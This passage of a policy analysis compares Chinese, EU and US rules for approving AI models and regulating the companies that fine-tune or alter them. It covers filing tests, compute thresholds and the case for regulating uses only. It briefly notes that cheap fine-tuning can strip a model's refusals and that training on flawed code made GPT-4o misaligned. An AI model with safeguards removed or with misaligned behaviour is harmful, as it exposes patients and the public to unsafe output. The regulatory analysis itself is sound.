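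In November the Commerce Department returned to chip exports, with closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). By early December no second order naming a company's models appeared to have become public. But the department does not normally publish is-informed letters, and the June order became known largely because Anthropic announced it.

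## China's register of generative AI services

China's list of approved AI services is public, unlike the secret US framework for frontier models. Most companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public need to be on the list. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a full filing and 955 products a lighter registration, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

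The earlier totals below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Products registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. Regulators added 224 registrations and 133 filings in September and October 2026, which suggests that more companies are building on models that another company has already taken through the full process.

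### Who must file

The register is based on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability".

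Officials read that phrase broadly, although it sounds as if it were about social media. *AI企业出海（二）* (刘, 段 and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, applies it to any service that generates text, pictures, code or video for the public. A dosing assistant for patients would therefore probably need to file, even though it has little to do with public opinion.

Article 17 does not mention model approval, but officials have built a separate review on top of it, usually called large-model filing. Many companies have to complete both this review and the older algorithm filing.

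### What a filing contains

The Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes the procedure in that city. A company collects a form from the provincial regulator, assesses its own product, and submits the results with test accounts. Provincial officials review the documents and run safety tests. If the product fails, the company corrects its paperwork or adjusts the model and tries again. If it passes, the national regulator does a second review and issues a filing number. A company that fails at the national stage has to start over. The name "filing" is misleading because the process works much like licensing.

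The documents include a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also supplies two test accounts, one with its content filters on and one with them off. This is a sensible way to deal with the difference between a model and a system, because officials can see how much of the product's good behaviour depends on the filters.

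Registration is for products that directly call a model already on the register. Local regulators handle it, and the company does not have to submit a security assessment report. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) lists some products registered in May and June 2026, including the taxi company Didi's customer service assistant, a popular dictionary, and an app from a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine in Gansu.

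Products already on sale must display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use. Users can look the number up, but they cannot tell whether the model answering them is the one officials tested. Even companies can misidentify the model. Sabio warns that the name in the register may differ from the commercial name, and that one provider may run several versions under separate filings.

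### The tests in the national standard

Companies prepare for the review with a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full text. The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to infringing privacy, and sets these minimum tests:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
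|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a separate bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
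| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

People and software each check a sample of the model's answers, and at least 90% of each sample must pass. This threshold applies to the model's direct output, before any filter changes it. Companies must update the question banks at least monthly. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least weekly.

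The company also samples each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting anything, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then samples the collected data and applies the same limit.

The limit on refusals is one of the standard's better ideas because without it, a company could pass the safety test with a model that refused almost everything. The filter in Li and colleagues' medical experiment similarly reduced unsafe answers by blocking the questions.

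The 90% mark is less reassuring for a medical product. Only two of the 31 risks concern services with special safety needs, such as medical information. One is content that grossly contradicts scientific knowledge, and the other is content too unreliable to help the user. The bank must have at least 20 questions on each. If a bank of 2,000 contains 20 questions about gross errors, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A dosing assistant could get all ten wrong and still score 99%. The standard separately requires medical services to have protections that suit their level of risk, but does not quantify this requirement.

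The company also writes its own questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, which could inflate the score. The regulators' own tests offer some protection, provided their questions are different and stay secret.

### Fine-tuned models and updates

According to Sabio, a company generally needs a full filing of its own if it fine-tunes a filed model, merges models, distils one into another or attaches a fine-tuning adapter, and then offers the result to the public. Sabio's guide comes from AppInChina, which sells help with these procedures, and local regulators may decide differently. But the guide is consistent with the official definition of registration, which covers only products that call a filed model directly.

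Suppose a supplier builds a dosing assistant for patients on a filed model:

- If it calls the model over the internet and adds only a system prompt and a new interface, registration will probably be enough.
- If it also connects the drug formulary, registration may still be enough, but Sabio advises asking the local regulator first.
- If it fine-tunes the model on pharmacy records, it will probably need a full filing.
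- If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it unaltered on its own servers, it will probably need a full filing too, even if the developer has filed a service that uses identical weights.

The third result is reasonable, since even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. The fourth makes more sense if the register lists services rather than models, because the second company has its own filters, logs and staff. If it listed models, officials would be reviewing the same weights twice.

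A supplier that had fine-tuned a model could avoid the longer route by saying that it had not. Sabio lists this misdescription among the common mistakes in applications. Officials who relied on the paperwork without a fingerprint check might miss it.

The rules for updates are looser. The standard requires a company to repeat its safety assessment after an "important" update and keep the record, but the company does this in-house and the standard does not define "important". Article 17 requires providers to report changes to an algorithm filing, but in its notice for September and October 2026 the regulator mentioned only one changed filing, though the register had well over a thousand services. Companies update their models much more often than that, so most updates probably do not appear in the public record.

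Officials may find it easier to notice when a service appears on a new kind of device than when its model's weights change. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### Who is outside the register

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, explain that the regulator added this exemption after public comments on its first draft. The exemption removed much of the burden on research and reassured companies that wanted to use AI tools internally.

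It also leaves a large gap for medicine. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model to advise its own doctors on doses does not appear to need a filing, even though a wrong answer could harm patients. The hospital probably does need one if it offers the same model to patients through an app. Sales to other businesses are harder to classify. Sabio says that closed services for a limited group of customers need case-by-case assessment, because local regulators differ on what counts as "the public".

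Some organisations keep their own registers. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for AI projects on campus, records whether a project has fine-tuned an existing model, whether that model is Chinese or foreign, whether it has a filing number, and who will use the result, from the developers alone to the general public. The university can therefore track altered models that the national register would not include.

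The Measures also don't cover people who download a model and run it for themselves, since they are not providing a service. A developer who only posts weights online probably isn't covered either. But the standard covers models that companies install on phones and other devices. The provider must activate the service through an official channel, screen the output with keyword lists, keep safety logs and send updates when the device is online. Three such phone services completed filings in September and October.

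### Enforcement, delay and cost

App stores were enforcing permit requirements before the Interim Measures took effect. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits required under China's rules on "deep synthesis", an earlier term for AI-generated media. App stores are a convenient place to enforce a whitelist because they can remove an app without examining its model.

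In 2026 the regulator ran a national campaign against abuses of AI applications. By July it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. Sabio reports that the campaign's targets included failure to file or register.

Only about 1,600 services and products were on the register at the end of June, so more than 12,000 of the 14,000 products the regulator acted against were not on it. The regulator's total does not show the exact number, and some of these products may not have needed to register. Still, the figures suggest that a lot of AI reached the Chinese public without going through the register, and that officials found much of it only afterwards.

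There is less evidence on delay and cost. Sabio advises companies to allow several weeks to several months for registration, and describes full filing as significantly more complex. Officials have no national deadline for deciding on a registration. Companies must also pay for testing, content moderation, hosting in China and often legal help, which is easier for Didi than for a start-up with five employees.

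Local governments cover some of these costs. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (崔, 范 and colleagues) lists dozens of local schemes that reward or subsidise filed models. Hangzhou offers up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), based on what the company spent on testing and related work, and several cities and districts pay up to one million yuan. Xiamen also reimburses up to 30% of what companies spend on filed models to build AI agents. These payments give companies a reason to file besides fear of punishment, and their customers a reason to prefer filed models.

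Investors add to the pressure to file. 刘 and colleagues advise AI companies to expect questions about their filings before a funding round, so a company with an unfiled service may lose an investment even if the regulator never notices the service.

None of this shows that the register has made AI safer. The published figures cover approvals, removals and subsidies, but not rates of harm.

### Safety and political control

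The case that the register is mainly a censorship tool begins with the standard's first group of risks, headed "content that violates the socialist core values concept". This group includes inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity, alongside terrorism and pornography. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the 2024 draft, judged in its introduction that the draft primarily aimed to stop AI systems from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

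The numbers in the final version support this reading. Each risk in the first two groups, which cover core values and discrimination, needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, while every other risk needs only 20. The list of blocked keywords must include at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for other risks. The questions a model must refuse also need to cover only these two groups. "Endangerment of the physical or mental health of another" belongs to a different group, so a company could meet the minimum without including any questions about poisoning.

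The register can be defended as a safety measure because much of the standard would be uncontroversial anywhere. Companies must check models for hidden backdoors, get consent before training on personal information, accept complaints, let users opt out of training on their conversations, and let parents limit children's use. In a note on an earlier technical document from 2024, CSET wrote that some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised internationally, while others are specific to China's censored internet.

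The limit on refusals fits both readings. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a model can't avoid politics by refusing to answer. That makes it more useful to a student who asks about history, but its answer must still not violate core values, so the student will probably get an account that the authorities accept.

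Both readings are partly right, but the strictest numerical tests are for speech, and political speech gets the most attention. None of the 31 risks is specifically about help with biological weapons or hacking, although a regulator could treat either as a danger to national security. CSET also doubts how far officials can enforce the standard's more demanding parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

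## The EU AI Act: rules for models and rules for uses in one law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes some duties that depend on what an AI system is for and others on the developers of general-purpose models, however those models are later used. A company that alters another company's model may fall under both sets of duties, one of them or neither. Unlike China's register, the Act does not list the AI services that companies may offer to the public.

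### High-risk uses

A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the act, which includes sorting job applications, scoring people's credit, deciding who gets public benefits and influencing how people vote. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess. EU medical device law usually requires such an assessment for software that guides treatment, so a dosing assistant would normally be high-risk. The act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

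The provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system and offers it under its own name, has most of the duties. It must manage risks, check its data, keep technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

These duties cover every AI technique, from expert systems with hand-written rules to AI agents, but not tools without AI. A clinic that takes the same dose from a printed table has no duties under the act. So this layer is only partly a use rule. Whether the duties apply depends on the use, but most of them concern the product and fall on its maker.

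It is also weaker than product approval. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may currently need an outside assessor. Makers of the other systems, such as recruitment tools, check their own compliance.

### General-purpose models

The second layer applies to models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even if its training used 10^24 operations. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

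Providers of these models must document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

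A provider can contest this classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. This limit seems right, because fine-tuning can remove many safeguards and leave the model's abilities in place.

None of this requires permission before release. The Commission also treats a model as the same model however much its original provider retrains it. A draft from April 2025 would have counted very heavy retraining by the provider as a new model, but the final version applies that test only to retraining by other companies, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. The provider has no approval to lose when it retrains, but it must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing it.

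### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules. Technical standards were late, and many member states had not set up their authorities in time. National Law Review warns companies against reading the change as a broad pause, and the dates support that warning.

| Part of the act | When it applies |
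|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, or from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to mark AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
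| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and for child abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The EU currently regulates general-purpose models more fully than most high-risk uses of them. Other laws cover some of these uses. For example, a dosing assistant already has to comply with EU medical device law.

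Systems that reach the market before the high-risk dates will be exempt from those duties until their design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a dosing assistant in July 2028, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The transition spares companies from having to reassess old products, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. Owners of old voting machines have a similar incentive, because their certificates don't expire.

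The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, EUbusiness reports. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Parliament and Council also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of many AI systems whose model and software come from the same company or group. ChatGPT is covered because OpenAI makes both. A start-up that builds a similar chatbot on OpenAI's model would usually answer to a national authority, as would the maker of a medical device. The AI Office's inspectors may enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give them access to its system. A company that refuses an inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each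 day of delay.

### A ban that reaches altered models

The newest ban covers both makers and users of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who has not consented. A company may not offer a system for this purpose. It also may not offer a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and users can get them "without requiring significant technical modification". A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the forbidden purpose.

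Suppose a developer publishes the weights of an image model that normally refuses these requests, and another company fine-tunes it and sells a "nudify" app. The app's seller breaks the ban whichever model it started from. The developer's responsibility depends on whether the fine-tuning was a significant technical modification, a phrase the law does not define. If courts look at cost, an afternoon of fine-tuning may be insignificant, and the developer could be responsible for weak safeguards. It may be significant if they look at its effect on the model instead.

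The ban does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, because the act's definition of a deployer excludes them. Criminal law therefore applies instead to somebody who alters a model and makes such images privately.

### How a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Once the high-risk rules apply, their duties can move from one company to another. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

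- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- substantially modifies the system;
- changes the purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. A provider therefore benefits from listing its expected updates in advance, as with UpDoc's change plan in the United States.

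The third route involves no technical work. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for an initial screening of a few job applicants. In their view, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks every result. The employer would then need to document and assess a product whose inner workings it cannot see.

The European Parliament and Council strengthened the original provider's duty to help in such cases. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing, and it can now be fined if it doesn't. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use.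 An employer who ignores that sentence takes on all of the new provider's duties without any right to the company's help.

### One-third of the original compute

The act does not specify when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission decided in its guidelines that this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than one-third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

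Typical fine-tuning falls far below this threshold, as the formula in the US export rule (6 × parameters × tokens) shows. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24. If a supplier then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of pharmacy records, that takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8, or 4.2 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold. To reach it, the supplier would need five trillion tokens, a third of what the developer used.

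If an hour on one of Nvidia's H100 chips costs $2 and the chip runs at 40% of its maximum speed, the fine-tuning costs about $60, while reaching the threshold would cost about $3 million.

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for any other. The 70-billion-parameter model is below 10^25, so its threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22 if its training compute were unknown, roughly 63 times lower than the threshold based on the actual figure. A company can therefore become a provider after using less compute if it modifies a model whose training compute is unknown. The pharmacy supplier would still be almost 800 times below the lower threshold.

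A company that crosses the line need only document its own modification, summarise the data it added and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the company takes on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk in the new version.

Control of the weights and a developer's ban on EU use can matter more than the arithmetic. When a hospital fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer keeps the weights. The Commission considers control of the weights important in deciding who made the modification, so the hospital may not count as the modifier. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider of the whole model, even if it hasn't changed the model.

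The table applies both layers to changes that a supplier might make, assuming that the high-risk rules are in force.

| What the supplier does | Provider of the model? | Provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a system prompt that turns a general chatbot into a dosing assistant | No | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
| Fine-tunes another company's dosing assistant on 100 million tokens | No | Yes, if the original assessment did not foresee the change and it affects compliance |
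| Trains a general model on six trillion more tokens and sells it for office work | Yes | No |
| Builds a dosing assistant on an unaltered model whose developer has excluded the EU | Yes | Yes |

### Is compute a fair sign of changed behaviour?

One argument for the threshold is that no regulator could supervise everyone who uploads an altered model to Hugging Face. Modifiers can usually estimate their compute before they begin, without hiring a lawyer or running a safety evaluation. The European Commission intends modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most fine-tuning stays free of providers' duties. Setting the threshold relative to the original model also avoids penalising people who work on small models, because training a small model on a given amount of data takes less compute.

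The duties themselves are another reason for restraint. Most concern documentation and copyright, and documenting a hospital's fine-tuning data would do little to protect a patient from a wrong dose. Rules for high-risk systems are better suited to preventing such errors because they apply to the finished product and its purpose.

Compute is a poor measure of behaviour, though. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples made it misaligned. If each example had 500 tokens, training the 70-billion-parameter model on them once would use about 1.3 × 10^18 operations, and the threshold is more than 1.6 million times higher. A new system prompt or reference database can also change behaviour without using any training compute.

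A compute threshold probably detects some of the changes that the Commission cares about better than others. Teaching a model substantial new abilities often takes a lot of training, so a large modification is a reasonable sign that the model has become more general or capable. Removing a model's refusals takes very little training, so the threshold is likely to miss it, even though it may be the quickest way to increase the systemic risk of a model that already has dangerous knowledge.

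Modern training methods may also bring modifiers closer to the line than the pharmacy example suggests. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial stage may have accounted for 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. That would be two-thirds of the compute used in the initial stage. A separate company that did this much training on a published base model would be well over the line. The Commission expects more modifiers to cross it over time.

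The final guidelines also leave out a useful safeguard from the April draft. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, or 22% of the original compute. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the 10^25 level at which the act presumes systemic risk. Under the draft, crossing that level would have made the second company a provider. Hacker and Holweg supported that test because it stopped companies from avoiding the stricter duties by dividing up the work. Under the one-third line alone, neither company would have to treat the result as a model with systemic risk, unless the Commission intervened for another reason.

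The threshold also conflicts with the principle, from Meyers and colleagues' paper for the think tank CERRE, that the law should not favour one way of dividing work among firms over another. If an original provider retrains its model with a fifth of the original compute, it must update its documentation, but an independent company that does the same training has no obligations as a model provider. The original provider cannot avoid the requirement by hiring a contractor, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. The need to spare small modifiers explains some of this unequal treatment, but not why a large technology company should benefit too.

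The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such big changes will affect systemic risk. This reasoning implies that the provider of a model with systemic risk should consider smaller, more predictable changes, including cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. The provider can refuse suspicious fine-tuning jobs when the model runs on its own servers, but for an open-weight model it has to assess such changes before publishing the weights.

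### Open-source models

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU do not need a representative there. The European Commission justifies these exemptions by saying that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already provides much of the transparency the documents are meant to achieve.

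The exemption does not cover every open-weight model. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires large companies to ask for separate permission. Llama 3 would not qualify, for example, because Meta's licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A provider may still forbid especially dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups.

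Even the provider of a fully open model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because the weights reveal little about either. An open model that poses systemic risk gets no exemption. The US export control of 2025, by contrast, exempted published weights however powerful the model was.

The EU's approach is the more cautious, but the duties it imposes are hardest to carry out after a model is released. The provider of a powerful open model can still evaluate it and report incidents it hears about, but it can't add a new filter to copies that other people run on their own hardware.

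Open models also create a problem for high-risk products. Under the revised Article 25, the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information and technical help that the maker needs. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. A small company that downloads a Chinese open-weight model for its dosing assistant may therefore need a written agreement and find nobody willing to sign one. The published licence and documentation might meet this requirement, but the text does not settle this, and a breach can lead to a fine.

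A model's provider is the person who uploads it, not the website that hosts it. The rules apply only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include models supplied for free. So a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model and posts the result for fun is probably not covered by the rules for models, however much compute they use.

### Proposals for people who modify models

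Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but add a second test based on consequences. Anyone who customised a model would have to work out what could go wrong, how serious and likely each failure would be, and how easily someone would notice it. If they found a major new risk, they would become a provider, however little compute they had used. Hacker and Holweg analysed the April draft, but their proposal applies equally well to the final version.

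For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally not make the company a provider, but connecting it to a nuclear safety agency's files might. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually be a minor change, unlike fine-tuning on hate speech or changing the weights to remove refusals.

This test uses the right criterion, but applying it requires predicting a change's effects, and few people would have expected that training on flawed code could change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. A small supplier also has an interest in concluding that its own change is harmless.

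Hacker and Holweg's plan for "federated compliance", in which the developer and the modifier share the work, depends less on prediction. It adds a voluntary store of unmodified reference models to their two rounds of testing. A developer that did not deposit its model could face a legal presumption that any fault was its own. They would also replace the choice between full provider duties and none with two levels of duties. Substantial modifications would need a risk evaluation before release, while minor ones would need only an internal analysis and a record.

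They also want liability law to use the same definition of a substantial modification. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, makes a company liable as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. A single definition would be simpler for companies, but importing the one-third threshold with it would be a mistake, because a model fine-tuned for $60 can injure a patient as badly as one fine-tuned for $3 million. The Commission has stated that its guidelines do not apply to liability.

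Williams and colleagues compare three broader options. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for instance by requiring some of them to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. They could instead make the original developers guard against harmful modifications, or they could pass no new rules, rely on voluntary guidance and clarify how liability law applies.

They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and duties on original developers. Direct rules for modifiers would follow only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order is sensible because there are far fewer original developers than modifiers, and original developers generally have more money and expertise. But duties on developers may lead them to forbid useful modifications, and leave a regulator with little it can do if a developer's safeguards fail.

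Their paper draws on case studies from other industries, including generic drugs and altered aircraft. The maker of a generic drug does not usually repeat the original clinical trials, but it must show that its product delivers the same active ingredient to the body in essentially the same way. Similarly, a company that fine-tuned a model could reuse the original developer's evidence if it showed that the safety results had not fallen. Unlike a generic drug, however, a fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from the original, so the company would have to show that the model had become better at dosing and no worse at refusing dangerous requests.

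Aviation offers a better way to draw the line. In Europe, a company that makes a major change to another manufacturer's aircraft needs a separate certificate for that change, while a minor change follows a simpler procedure. Whether a change is major depends on how it affects the aircraft's safety, so even a cheap alteration to the controls can qualify. A comparable rule for AI would depend less on compute and more on test results before and after the change. It would work for a supplier that sells a dosing assistant to hospitals, because they can ask for the certificate before they buy. It would be less effective for altered weights that circulate online, because copies of a model don't have registration numbers as aircraft do.

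## US proposals of 2026 to approve models or to regulate only their uses

The EU regulates both models and their uses in one law. The US Congress has not yet passed a general law of either kind, and many advocates treat the two as alternatives. Some want Congress to regulate only what people do with models. Others want an independent party to examine the most powerful models before release, and by early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for such examinations.

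### The case for regulating only uses

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, argues that anyone can copy released weights, so licensing models cannot contain them and would mostly burden companies that obey the law. The US Constitution may also protect publishing weights as speech. In the article's view, rules on use avoid these problems because duties can increase with the risk of the use, and the authorities can enforce them through app stores, cloud companies and payment systems.

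Other supporters compare AI with older tools. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, points out in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer but has no separate rules for making hammers. It argues that rules on how engineers build models do not directly protect consumers, since a fraudster is liable with or without them. Jeremy Howard, in the passage that Willison quotes, argues that making creators liable would leave general-purpose tools to big companies with well-funded legal teams.

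Some US laws already regulate uses of AI rather than models. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still governs how AI tools handle patients' data, as Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* points out. The Federal Trade Commission bans fake product reviews but does not pursue the makers of foundation models for them, according to *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article expresses doubt that any safeguard in a model could tell an honest customer who wants help with a review from a spammer.

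Fake reviews are a good example for the side that would regulate only uses. The model's output is harmless in itself, and the wrong is posting it under a false name. The business that buys the reviews usually has an address and a bank account, so regulators can find and fine it.

### Copying, cost and free speech

The argument from copying holds for weights that are already public. But before publication, the developer normally has the only copies, so a licence requirement can delay or prevent release. Delay is most useful when nobody else has published a comparable model, and of little use when a foreign developer already has.

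The argument about burden has some support from senators who want more federal oversight. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) warned in August that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. But the senators were objecting to improvised restrictions such as the June export order, and their letter also says that the government cannot be passive about dangerous abilities.

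Rules on uses can also cost more than rules on models. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* endorses the argument that regulating by use or risk sounds friendlier to markets but often reaches much further. Suppose a record-keeping rule costs each of about 6,000 US hospitals $20,000 a year, or $120 million in total. Licensing that cost each of ten leading developers $10 million would total less, at $100 million. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of delayed releases, which could easily reverse the comparison, but they show why the number of people a rule covers matters as much as its strictness.

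The free-speech argument is unsettled. Two decisions after the withdrawn encryption ruling of 1999 gave the government more power to regulate code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what the code does if the regulation passes intermediate scrutiny. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

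Under the intermediate test, a rule must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden much more speech than necessary. Preventing attacks on hospitals would surely count as a substantial interest. The government would have more trouble showing that its licence helped prevent them if people could already download an equally capable model from abroad. A court might also apply a stricter test if officials could refuse a licence without clear standards or a quick appeal.

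The constitutional objection matters mainly for open weights. A developer that keeps its weights private and sells answers over the internet has a weaker claim that a licence requirement stops it from publishing. Congress could therefore require approval for closed models and exempt open ones. That would reduce the constitutional risk, but it would not restrict open models, which are the easiest way to get a model without safeguards.

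### What app stores, clouds and payment companies can reach

Duties that scale with risk are workable, since the EU AI Act has them and the FDA proposes something similar for medical software, but enforcing them is harder. The table shows which businesses could intervene when somebody has fine-tuned an open-weight model to stop refusing requests.

| How people use the altered model | App store | Cloud company | Payment company |
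|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up sells it as a therapy app | Can remove the app | Can close the account | Can stop payments |
| A gang runs it on rented servers | No role | Can act if it learns of the abuse | Sees only the rent |
| One person runs it on a home computer | No role | No role | No role |

The first row covers a large share of ordinary commercial harm. In China, an app store removed nearly 100 chatbot apps in one day, which suggests that the method works for such harm. In the second row, the cloud company knows that a customer is renting processors but may not know what the model is writing. It could ask customers who they are, but a gang can lie or rent from a company abroad.

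None of the parties listed in the table can act in the case in the third row. An enthusiast can run a compressed copy of a 70-billion-weight model on a workstation without an internet connection. Some private uses can still be controlled. Someone who asks the model what dose of a prescription drug is fatal still has to get the drug, and a pharmacist may refuse to supply it. But someone who gets working attack code from the model can use it without going through a licensed professional.

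### Attackers whom nobody can identify

The strongest argument against relying on use rules alone is that punishment deters only people who expect it to reach them. In the simplest model of deterrence, a person is put off if

*chance of punishment × size of penalty > gain from breaking the rule*

Suppose a clinic could save $50,000 a year by skipping pharmacists' checks, and inspectors catch one offender in five. A fine above $250,000 should deter the clinic, which could probably pay it. Now suppose a criminal gang expects to make $2 million from locking a hospital's computers and has a 1% chance of being punished. To deter the gang, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million, which the gang could not pay, and its members may live in a country that will not arrest them. An attacker working for a hostile government may have almost no fear of punishment.

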